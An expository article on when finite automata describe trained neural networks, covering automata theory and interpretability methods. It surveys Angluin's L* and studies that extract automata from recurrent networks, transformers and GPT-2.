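# Finite-state descriptions of algorithms that language models learn

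## Automata, states and what it means for one to describe a model

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A fixed table determines the next state from the current state and the symbol, and the machine's answer depends on the state it ends in. A turnstile and the pattern matcher in a text editor both work this way.

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody writes their algorithms by hand. They solve many tasks that a small automaton could also solve, such as working out which weekday falls nine days after a Tuesday or whether a lamp is on after seven flips of its switch. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give more practical examples, such as producing JSON whose braces nest to a fixed depth or tracking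 where an AI agent is in a workflow. When a model answers such questions correctly, whether the automaton describes what the model does depends on how strictly one defines "describes".

The question is older than language models. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified neuron that either fires or stays quiet at each tick of a clock, depending on which of its neighbours fired one tick before. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which patterns of past input a network of such neurons can signal by firing one particular cell. He found that they are the patterns one can build from patterns of fixed length by three operations: taking either of two patterns, putting one after another, and repeating one any number of times. Kleene called them "regular events". The work appeared in print in 1956, and its notation, first used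 to analyse neural networks, became what programmers now know as regular expressions.

### The parity machine and its relatives

The running example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. An automaton for this task needs two states.

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | no |
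| Odd | Odd | Even | yes |

On the string 1011, the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd at the 0, returns to Even, and ends in Odd. It correctly accepts the string, since 1011 has three 1s.

The general definition of a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, goes back to *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959). A DFA consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of input symbols, a transition function δ that gives a next state δ(q, σ) for every state q and symbol σ, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. Applying δ repeatedly extends it from single symbols to whole strings, so that δ(q, xy) = δ(δ(q, x), y). The state reached after reading x is therefore all one needs to know about x to work out where xy leads. Kleene had already put the same idea in terms of the past, with each state corresponding to a class of possible histories and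 the machine's later behaviour depending on its history only through that class.

A regular language is a set of strings that some DFA recognizes, meaning that it accepts those strings and no others. Kleene's theorem states that regular expressions describe exactly these sets. One such expression for parity is `0*10*(10*10*)*`, where the star means "zero or more times". It matches strings that have a single 1, then any further 1s in pairs, with 0s anywhere.

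A Moore machine is a finite automaton that outputs a label for each state, which is useful because yes-or-no answers are often too coarse. The parity machine could output "even" or "odd", and a machine for weekdays could output one of seven names. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that several common ways of training a network on a regular language amount to different labellings of one automaton. The network may have to output the current state, whether the string so far belongs to the language, or the set of symbols that could legally come next. For parity, the set of legal next symbols is {0, 1} in Even and {0, 1, end of string} in Odd. Different states can also share a label. A machine that counts modulo 4 and outputs only whether the count is divisible by 4 has three states labelled "no", and a learner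 has to tell them apart from later outputs.

A transducer writes an output string as it reads its input. If the parity machine writes a 1 whenever it lands in Odd and a 0 whenever it lands in Even, it turns 1011 into 1101. A two-state transducer can also add two binary numbers if it reads their digits in pairs from the least significant end, using its state to store the carry. Reversing a string takes far more memory, because the first symbol of the output is the last symbol of the input.

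### How many states a task needs

A string z is a distinguishing continuation for two strings x and y if the correct answer for xz differs from the correct answer for yz. If such a z exists, a machine that answers correctly must be in different states after reading x and after reading y. If it were in the same state, reading z would take it to the same final state in both cases, and it would give the same answer.

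Two prefixes belong to the same class when no continuation distinguishes them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many classes, and the number of classes is then the smallest number of states any DFA for the language can have. The argument just given proves half of this, since it shows that every class needs at least one state of its own. The other half is proved by building a machine whose states are the classes. When it reads σ, the machine moves from the class of x to the class of xσ. Any x in the class gives the same result, because two prefixes that no continuation distinguishes remain indistinguishable after the same symbol is appended to both.

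For parity, the empty continuation separates the empty string from the string 1, because the first has an even number of 1s and the second has an odd number. The automaton therefore needs at least two states. Two prefixes whose counts of 1s are both even, or both odd, get the same answer after every continuation, so there are exactly two classes and the table above is the smallest possible.

The language a^n b^n contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Let i and j be different numbers, and compare the prefixes a^i and a^j. Appending b^i to the first gives a string in the language, but appending it to the second does not. So every number of a's needs its own state, and since there is no largest number, no finite automaton recognizes the language. Rabin and Scott used a similar argument for the strings 0^n 1 0^n, which also require an unbounded count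 to recognize.

### Lookup trees and astronomically large machines

That proof relies on inputs of every length, so it no longer applies once the length is capped. If n runs only from 0 to N, a DFA with 2N + 2 states recognizes a^n b^n. More generally, any function is finite-state on inputs up to a fixed length, because an automaton can have a separate state for every possible string. These states form a tree that branches once for each symbol, and each node is labeled with the correct answer for its string. For binary strings of up to ten symbols, the tree has 2,047 nodes and can represent parity, primality or randomly assigned answers.

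So we learn nothing about a model from the mere fact that some finite automaton reproduces its answers on every test string of up to ten symbols. Kleene saw the same problem in explaining behaviour. A human life contains only finitely many moments, so one could in principle account for it with separate circuitry for each possible delay between a stimulus and its effect. In Kleene's example, Solomon Grundy burns his hand on a stove on Monday. One nerve net makes him avoid the stove on Tuesday, a partly different one does so on Wednesday, and so on for the rest of his life. Kleene's remedy was to treat the organism as though it were immortal and ask what a finite mechanism could do forever. This is an idealization, but it models the real problem of how a fairly small mechanism produces complex behaviour over a long time.

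Like the tree, a neural network with a constant number of layers can memorize any automaton's behaviour on all strings of length T, if it is wide enough to store |Σ|^T cases (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*).

A language model is also finite-state as a whole, though this too is less interesting than it sounds. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) counts a language model as finite-state if it produces only finitely many different probability distributions over the next symbol. Any model with a limited context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once, is therefore finite-state. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) calculate the size of the resulting machine. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are on the order of T^K possible window contents, each of which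 is a state. Generating a token moves the machine to the next state by adding that token to the window and, if the window is already full, dropping the oldest one. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, about 10^9632 transitions have non-zero probability, while its training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Finite numerical precision also makes a model finite-state, since a device with b bits of memory has at most 2^b configurations.

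Rabin and Scott remarked that a real machine may have billions of states, but that only their finiteness matters for the theory. When describing a trained model, the size of the description matters more than its finiteness. It must be much smaller than a list of the cases it covers, and it must also be correct on inputs that were not used to choose it.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) shows a network changing during training from a tree-shaped automaton to a finite one that generalizes. The network was recurrent, meaning that it updates a single vector of activations at each input symbol, and it was trained on the parity of all binary strings of up to ten symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every stage of training by treating each distinct activation vector as a state. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree that fitted the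 training strings. At about the moment the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and every transition led to an existing state. The network then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Some 103,460 pairs of activation vectors merged, and in every pair the two prefixes agreed on all future outputs, which is exactly the condition for merging states under the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

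### Where a transformer could keep a state

A recurrent network's mechanism closely resembles an automaton's, because the network's activations after symbol t depend only on its activations after symbol t − 1 and on the new symbol. Most language models are transformers, which lack this recurrence.

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single symbols. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the running vector at each position, which is called the residual stream. A layer consists of attention, the only part that moves information between positions, and a small feedforward network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) that works on each position separately.

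Attention lets a position look back at earlier ones. In the notation of Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, an attention head at position j computes

h_j = Σ exp(L_ij) V α_i / Σ exp(L_ij),

where both sums run over the positions i up to and including j, α_i is the vector at position i, V is a learned matrix, and L_ij is a score for how relevant position i is to position j. The result is a weighted average. If one score is far above the others, the head in effect copies from a single place. If all scores are equal, it takes a plain average, and over a string of bits that average is the share of 1s so far. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

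A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so the number of sequential steps equals the number of layers. There may be as few as six layers, while the input may run to thousands of tokens. A six-layer transformer that outputs the correct state after a hundred symbols in one pass cannot have applied the transition table a hundred times in a row. It must have computed the state in a more parallel way (the algebra of transition monoids and Krohn–Rhodes theory determines when that is possible). The residual stream may still represent the state, or the state may appear only in the final answer.

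### Outputs, decodable states, causal use

Someone who says that an automaton describes a transformer may therefore be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest sense in which an automaton describes a model requires only that the two give the same answers over some stated range of inputs. One can check this by running both. Angluin's L* algorithm can build a candidate automaton from queries to the model. Because the automaton is compared with the model rather than with the task's correct answers, it can match a model that gets the task wrong, provided it makes the same mistakes.

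A stronger claim is that one can read the automaton's states from the model's activations. The usual method is to train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression. The experimenter runs the model on many strings, records the activations at some layer and position, labels each record with the state the automaton would be in, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on strings it was not trained on, the activations contain the state in a form the probe can extract, though not necessarily in a form the model uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues more generally that probing is correlational, so a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no part in the model's behaviour. A powerful probe may also compute the state itself. For example, if the residual stream merely holds copies of ten input bits, a large enough classifier can learn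 to compute their parity, and its success then reveals little about the model.

The strongest claim is that the model uses these states and transitions to arrive at its answers. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires intervening on the model. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeats the base run with some of its activations replaced by those from the source run and checks the answer. For example, if the base is 11010 and the source is 10010, then after the third symbol the base is in Even and the source is in Odd, and both have the symbols 1 and 0 still to come. The base run normally ends in Odd. If the automaton describes the model correctly, patching the activations that are supposed to hold the state after the third symbol should make it end in Even.

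*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports this kind of patching on a permutation-tracking task, one attention head or MLP layer at a time. The components that changed the answer were mostly MLP layers. For a whole algorithm, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a simple score called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network still agree. A network can score perfectly on ordinary inputs and lower on the swaps, as an example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates. This failure counts against one proposed location for the algorithm's variables, but another location might still pass.

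The freedom to keep looking for a better location is also a weakness of the method. Models rarely store a variable in one neuron, so researchers usually fit an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, and then swap one of those coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, such maps matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm with 100% accuracy, even though those models could not do the algorithm's task, which was to choose which of two people a sentence should name next.

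Restricting the map to linear functions removes that absurdity, but a linear map can still give a false positive. Suppose one direction in the activations separates even strings from odd ones, though nothing later in the model uses it, and a different direction pushes the answer towards "odd". A fitted linear map can combine the two, so that a swap appears to show the model using a parity state. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found spurious links of this kind in trained language models, on two-digit addition and on grammatical agreement. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for the causal claim. That seems right, and it means that a high patching score deserves more trust when the map is simple and other evidence supports the same conclusion.

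Some of that other evidence comes from comparing layers, because algorithms that track the same states can differ in what a probe recovers at each layer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) predicts that, for one way of tracking permutations, a probe for whether the permutation is even or odd should reach full accuracy at a fixed depth, while a probe for the complete permutation should keep improving in deeper layers.

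### A parity model that probably counts

Parity is a case where the outputs match but the causal claim very likely fails. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata, including parity, and for every automaton the best training run exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. On such sequences, the two-state table describes the parity model's answers very well.

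They then changed the proportion of 1s, which had been one half in training. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and sorting the results by the number of 1s in each string showed that the errors occurred at counts that had been rare in training. (When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the number of 1s in 100 symbols lies between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time.) A recurrent network made no errors on the same test. They propose that the transformer adds up the 1s by attention and then uses an MLP to look up whether the total is even or odd, and that this lookup is unreliable for totals that were rare in training.

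If this is correct, the model internally represents a count with a hundred or so possible values, while the automaton has two states. A probe near the output would still easily find "even" and "odd", because these are the answers. But the model would compute the parity at position 41 by counting from the input again, not by updating the parity at position 40. Overwriting the stored parity at position 40 should therefore leave the next answer unchanged, whereas if the model worked like the two-state automaton, the answer would flip. Liu and colleagues base their argument on accuracy at each count and did not examine the network's internals, so counting remains a hypothesis, though it accounts for where the errors occur.

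With only one layer, the counting method also has a limit that training cannot remove. Liu and colleagues describe a one-layer construction that computes parity by counting, but its MLP has to grow wider as the strings grow longer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no single one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. They count how many single-bit changes to an input alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits this average is n, because changing any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it can grow no faster than the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors. A one-layer model that agrees with the two-state machine on every string of up to 100 bits must therefore disagree with it on some longer string.

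## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Extraction methods use a trained model to build a candidate automaton, which can then be tested for whether it gives the same answers as the model. They are useful when a model has learned a task imperfectly. A model trained on parity, for example, may not follow the two-state machine that solves the task, and then nobody knows in advance which automaton to test. Most extraction methods adapt a 1987 algorithm that identifies an unknown regular language through queries about it.

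### Angluin's L* algorithm

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest DFA for a regular language. L* needs a "teacher", meaning any source that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a string, and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

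Membership queries alone can never identify a regular language, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of answers, as explained in lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, since one could propose every automaton in turn, but this would take far too long. L* uses both kinds of query, which keeps the number of queries manageable.

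L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. The upper rows belong to prefixes that stand for states, and the lower rows extend those prefixes by one symbol to show where each transition leads. If two prefixes have different rows, the suffix of any column where the rows differ is a distinguishing continuation, so the prefixes must lead to different states. If their rows are equal, L* provisionally treats them as the same state.

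A table defines an automaton only if it is closed and consistent. It is closed if every lower row also occurs among the upper rows. If one does not, some transition leads to a state with no representative yet, and L* moves that row's prefix to the upper part. The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is appended to both. If they do not, L* has wrongly merged two states. It then adds a column whose suffix is the appended symbol followed by the existing suffix on which the two extended rows differ (course notes *Learning Automata*, 2024).

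For example, L* can learn the language of strings over a and b in which the number of a's is divisible by 3. It starts with the empty string ε as its only upper prefix and only suffix. The strings ε and b are in the language and a is not. No upper row matches the row of a, so the table is not closed and L* moves a to the upper prefixes. The extensions aa and ab are both outside the language, as a is, so every lower row now has a match. The table is also consistent because the two upper rows differ. The first hypothesis therefore has two states, an accepting one for ε and a rejecting one for a. This machine stays in the rejecting state once it has read an a, so it accepts only strings with no a's.

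The teacher returns the counterexample aaa, which is in the language. L* adds aaa and all its prefixes to the upper prefixes. The rows for a and aa are now equal because neither string is in the language, but appending a to each gives aa, which is not in the language, and aaa, which is. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix a as a second column.

| Prefix | In the language? | In the language after appending a? |
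|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aaa | yes | no |
| b | yes | no |
| ab | no | no |
| aab | no | yes |
| aaaa | no | no |
| aaab | yes | no |

The top four rows are the upper part of the table. The new column distinguishes a from aa, so there are now three different rows, one for each remainder modulo 3. The table is closed and consistent, and the three-state machine it defines is correct. The run needed answers for 14 different strings, plus two equivalence queries.

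Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) give a general bound. If the smallest automaton has m states, the alphabet has k symbols and the longest counterexample has n symbols, L* needs at most m²(1 + k) + m log n membership queries and m equivalence queries. This bound does not depend on the size of the network, so a large network takes no more queries than a small one, provided that a small automaton describes it.

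### Recurrent networks as teachers

Running a network trained to accept or reject strings is enough to answer membership queries. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer because the network and the automaton might disagree on any of infinitely many strings.

The earliest extraction methods worked from a recurrent network's activations. In 1991 and 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues proposed treating clusters of activation vectors as the states of an automaton. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of activations into boxes. The method starts from the box that contains the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol, notes which box the network moves to, and repeats this from each new box until no more turn up. This approach has some theoretical support.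 According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its activations to match the language's automaton.

With d hidden units there are q^d boxes, which was manageable for the original networks with eight units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method with two intervals per unit on networks, the smallest of which had 2^50 boxes. After 1,000 seconds the method had not completed an automaton, and the unfinished ones often had more than 60,000 states. These automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that each activation vector may have been in a separate box, which would make the automaton little better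 than a lookup tree.

One method makes the network the teacher for L* and uses a partition of the activation space only to search for counterexamples. The partition starts as a single region. When L* proposes an automaton, the method explores the automaton and the partition in parallel, shortest strings first. If the network and the automaton classify one of these strings differently, that string is a counterexample.

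A conflict also arises when two strings w₁ and w₂ land in the same region of the activation space but in different states of the proposed automaton. L* proposes only minimal automata, so some continuation s distinguishes the two states. The method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network and the automaton classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the network classifies w₁s and w₂s differently, so the region is too coarse, and the method divides it with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that fits a boundary between two groups of points. Every state in the final automaton is therefore supported by specific strings that the network classifies differently. The box method lacks this safeguard, so a badly chosen partition can add states that correspond to nothing in the network's behaviour.

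Weiss and colleagues first tried this on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two letters, long the standard benchmark. They recovered the right automaton for each in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages, and for 36 of them the extracted automaton accepted exactly the language the network had been trained on.

The researchers learned more about the networks from the extractions that failed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses with no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction revealed that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. More such strings followed, and the automaton kept growing. After 178 seconds it had 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was still close to chance, and the extraction ran out of time soon afterwards. Random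 testing of the same network for 400 seconds found no errors. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data was unlikely to reveal the problem, because that source rarely produces the kind of strings on which the network failed.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use no equivalence queries. They build a lookup tree for a sample of strings, label its nodes with the network's outputs, and merge two nodes if they have the same label and the network's activation vectors at those nodes point in nearly the same direction. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can handle strings outside the sample. The method worked for all seven Tomita languages. Extraction also became easier when they kept training a network after it reached perfect accuracy, because further training compressed its set of distinct states. Van Rossem and Saxe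 saw states merge in a similar way while their parity network was learning.

Ginn and colleagues have since revived clustering to build transducers that inflect words, which takes an expert about forty hours per language by hand. On unseen words, their transducers were as accurate as the hand-written ones for Cebuano (87%) and Tajik (94%), but for Tagalog they reached 38%, compared with 78% for the expert's. Networks trained only to accept or reject strings did not form clear enough clusters on this kind of data, so Ginn and colleagues trained theirs to predict every output symbol and added a penalty that favours finite-state behaviour. Their results show that a network can be trained to resemble a transducer, but not that ordinary training produces one.

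### Transformers without a running state

A transformer has no single vector that it updates from one symbol to the next, so the method must specify which activations to partition. Adriaensen and Maene chose those just before the unembedding, the final linear step that turns activations into scores for each possible output. The model's computation from a string x to this vector then corresponds to δ(q₀, x), the state that the automaton reaches after reading x. Nothing in the model has to correspond to the one-step table δ(q, σ). The rest of the method follows Weiss and colleagues, except that the cells of the observation table hold output labels instead of yes or no, so L* produces a Moore machine.

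The experiments used small one-layer transformers, trained on strings of 32 symbols to output the automaton's state after every symbol and tested on strings of 100. They covered seven languages over 0 and 1, with three training runs for each. All except parity are star-free, meaning they can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the repetition star. In the grid languages, 0 and 1 are steps in opposite directions along a row of squares, and a step beyond the end has no effect. In the bracket languages, 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it.

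| Language | Accuracy at the last ten positions | Average symbols before the first error | Runs in which extraction gave the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 1.000 | 101.0 (the maximum) | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 0.650 | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 0.950 | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
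| Parity | 0.458 | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

For the six star-free languages, extraction gave the target machine in 17 of 18 runs. In the remaining run, the transformer had not learned its language well, and extraction timed out after 30 seconds.

In two of the three parity runs, the extraction produced the correct two-state machine, although the transformers were at chance on long strings, a failure related to how they compute parity. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 50% of the time at the last ten positions of the test strings. Extraction stopped too early because the search for counterexamples starts with the shortest strings, on which these transformers were correct, and it ended before reaching the lengths at which they fail. A textbook automaton returned by L* is therefore good evidence about the model's answers on strings of roughly the length that the search explored,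 but weak evidence about longer ones. The depth-2 bracket models are a milder case. They made their first error after 45 symbols on average, so the target machine does not match them exactly at length 100 either.

The table is also limited evidence about the model's internal states. The regions of activation space line up with the automaton's states, but these transformers were trained to output the state, and the partition applies to the activations immediately before the output. A model that gives the right answers would almost certainly pass this test, however it computed them.

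Extraction proved more useful for finding mistakes in earlier studies of what transformers can learn. Some of those studies trained only on strings that belong to the language. Many automata have a garbage state, a rejecting state that no continuation can leave. In the language of only 1s, for instance, the automaton enters it at the first 0. Accepted strings never pass through a garbage state, so training only on them gives a model no examples of one. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers this way on the language of only 1s, accuracy at the end of the test strings fell to zero. The extracted automaton matched the transformers' answers perfectly, but it was the target without its garbage state, so the transformers had learned a simple language other than the intended one.

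Sequence accuracy, a popular way of scoring models, is also flawed because it ignores everything the model outputs after the first illegal symbol. The model predicts which symbols may legally come next, and it counts as accepting a string if it predicted that every symbol was legal and that the string could end where it does. For example, in depth-1 brackets, the legal strings are repetitions of 01. Suppose a model has instead learned the grid with two squares. On the string 001, the correct machine enters its garbage state at the second 0 and stays there, while the grid machine stays on the right-hand square at the second 0 and then steps back to the start. The grid machine's later predictions are wrong, but it has already marked the second 0 as illegal, so it rejects the string and is scored as correct. More generally, a grid machine with n squares and suitable labels scores perfectly on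 brackets of depth n − 1.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, regard transformers as having no state to extract. They therefore first train a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to produce a final vector that matches the transformer's last-layer vector at a marker placed at the start of the string. They then use the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. For eight of the sixteen languages they tried, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every string in the evaluation set.

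Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate network is unnecessary and that the extracted states belong to it rather than to the transformer. One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this objection. On parity, the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, yet the automaton extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. An automaton that faithfully described the recurrent network could not have done so much better than the network did, so the high figure did not come from successfully imitating the transformer's states. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the transitions a "simulation" of how the transformer processes a string.

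### Language models and next-token probabilities

The networks discussed so far accept or reject strings, or output a state. A language model instead outputs a probability for every possible next token. The corresponding machine is a probabilistic automaton, in which each state has a distribution over the next symbol, including the option of stopping. Two prefixes belong to the same state if adding the same continuation to both always leads the model to the same next-token distribution.

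In a neural network, two such distributions are almost never exactly equal, so an extraction algorithm needs a rule for which ones to treat as the same. The natural rule is to allow small differences, but Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, show that it may not give a unique grouping. If probabilities count as the same when they differ by at most 0.15, then 0.4 matches 0.5 and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6. There is no single correct way to group the three, and different groupings would give different automata.

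They also show that the theory can fail when a tolerance is allowed, because a model can then have an accurate small description even though the Myhill–Nerode criterion gives it infinitely many states. Their example is a model with one symbol, a, that either continues or stops at each step. It continues with probability 0.4 after prefixes of certain special lengths (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with ever larger gaps) and with probability 0.6 after all others. A one-state automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model after every prefix. But given prefixes of any two special lengths, appending enough a's to bring the shorter one to the next special length leaves the longer one short of its own next special length, so the two probabilities differ by 0.2. The criterion therefore assigns a different state to each special length.

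Their remedy is to use an equivalence, so that if one distribution matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. One option is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two distributions as the same if every symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. Another is to require that the same r symbols be the most probable in both. With an equivalence, the states are unique, and a generalization of L* finds them whenever there are finitely many. The drawback is some arbitrariness at the boundaries, since probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 can count as different while 0.501 and 0.509 count as the same.

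*Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The extracted automaton describes the combined behaviour of GPT-2 and a guide, a second automaton that allows only certain symbols at each step, rather than everything GPT-2 can write. The algorithm skips continuations to which the combination gives zero probability, which made it about 24 times faster than the standard version on random automata with 1,000 states.

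One experiment tested how GPT-2 completes "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", with a choice of ten fields of study. Only the two most probable fields were kept for each prompt, and these depended on whether the field names were encoded with a space in front. With the space, the top two for the man were medicine (0.57) and engineering (0.43). Without it, they were art (0.72) and math (0.28). The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats "medicine" as a single token when it has the space but otherwise splits it into "med", "ic" and "ine". The word's probability is then the product of three token probabilities, each of which is at most 1. The automata extracted with and without the space describe the same network with the same weights, so an automaton extracted from a language model describes the model together with a particular way of encoding its input.

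In another experiment, the guide restricted GPT-2 to writing numbers between 0 and 1 one digit at a time. Carrasco and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the learned automaton, and standard statistical tests found no difference between the two sets. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits at once. The automaton still matched GPT-2's distribution over ten equal intervals, which in effect compares only the first digit, but the distributions clearly differed over twenty intervals. The larger alphabet made the approximation worse, even though the learning algorithm had ten times as long to run.

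### Nested brackets and trees

No finite automaton recognizes brackets nested to arbitrary depth. When Weiss and colleagues ran their method on networks trained on balanced brackets, every automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings. One alternative is to extract a more powerful kind of machine.

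da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, represent a string of brackets as a tree. An opening bracket is a node with two branches, one for whatever the pair encloses and one for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. A tree automaton works from the leaves upward and determines each node's state from its symbol and the states of its branches. Its table is finite, but the tree can be as deep as the string requires. L* has a version for trees, and da Silva and Yovine answer its equivalence queries by testing random trees, so the method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers and also works for transformers.

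An earlier method for recurrent networks queried the network only on properly nested strings and assumed that it rejected all others. Under the same assumption, da Silva and Yovine extracted a two-state tree automaton from a transformer trained on balanced brackets, and the automaton matched the correct grammar exactly. When they dropped the assumption and queried the transformer on badly nested strings as well, the automaton grew to 53 states. In 12,001 queries with unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted 9,535, about half with too many closing brackets and half with too many opening ones. A model that had learned to check brackets would have accepted none of them, but the extraction algorithm chose the strings, so four in five is not the transformer's error rate on typical strings.

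The two-state result therefore depended heavily on the assumption. Under the original method, a test program that accepted every string also yielded a two-state automaton, because it gives the same answers on balanced strings as a program that checks brackets correctly. An automaton can match a model's outputs perfectly over a chosen range of inputs and still miss most of what the model does, if the range leaves out the inputs on which the candidates differ.

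### Sampling, vocabularies and automata that keep growing

L* is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly, and nobody has a practical way to do that for neural networks in general. The method of Weiss and colleagues stops when the proposed automaton agrees with the partition of the activation space, but the network may differ from both. In one of their experiments, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

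Random sampling at least provides a statistical guarantee. At the i-th equivalence query, da Silva and Yovine test

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random trees. An automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of trees passes all n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn) = δ/2^i. Summed over all the queries, the chance of ever accepting such an automaton is at most δ. The numbers are modest. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the values they used for the transformer, the formula gives 74 trees for the first query.

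The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples come from. If few random strings belong to the language, an automaton that rejects nearly everything will be wrong on very few of them. This happened with one of the bracket networks of Weiss and colleagues, whose alphabet also contained the 26 letters. With random sampling, L* learned brackets nested only two deep, and the automaton agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings. Searching with the partition increased the depth to eight and the agreement to 99.98%. In effect, sampling can confirm that an automaton captures a model's behaviour only if one already knows which inputs produce interesting behaviour.

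Real vocabularies also make L* hard to apply, because every state needs a transition for every symbol and L* has to fill in a table row for each. With 10 states, 10 suffixes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has about five million cells. The classifiers in these experiments had alphabets of between 2 and 38 symbols, and the GPT-2 study used a guide to keep the choice of symbols small. Even a large finite alphabet suits numerical data poorly, because the rule may depend on whether one value is higher than an earlier one. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore extracts register automata, which can store a few input values and compare later ones with them. It too checks agreement with the network by sampling, so its guarantees are statistical.

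When no small automaton fits a model, L* keeps adding states, at least one for each new counterexample, until it reaches the time limit, as it did with the email network. The result is the last automaton it proposed. This automaton can still be slightly more accurate than the textbook machine, as Adriaensen and Maene found for parity, but no one could learn much from it as a description.

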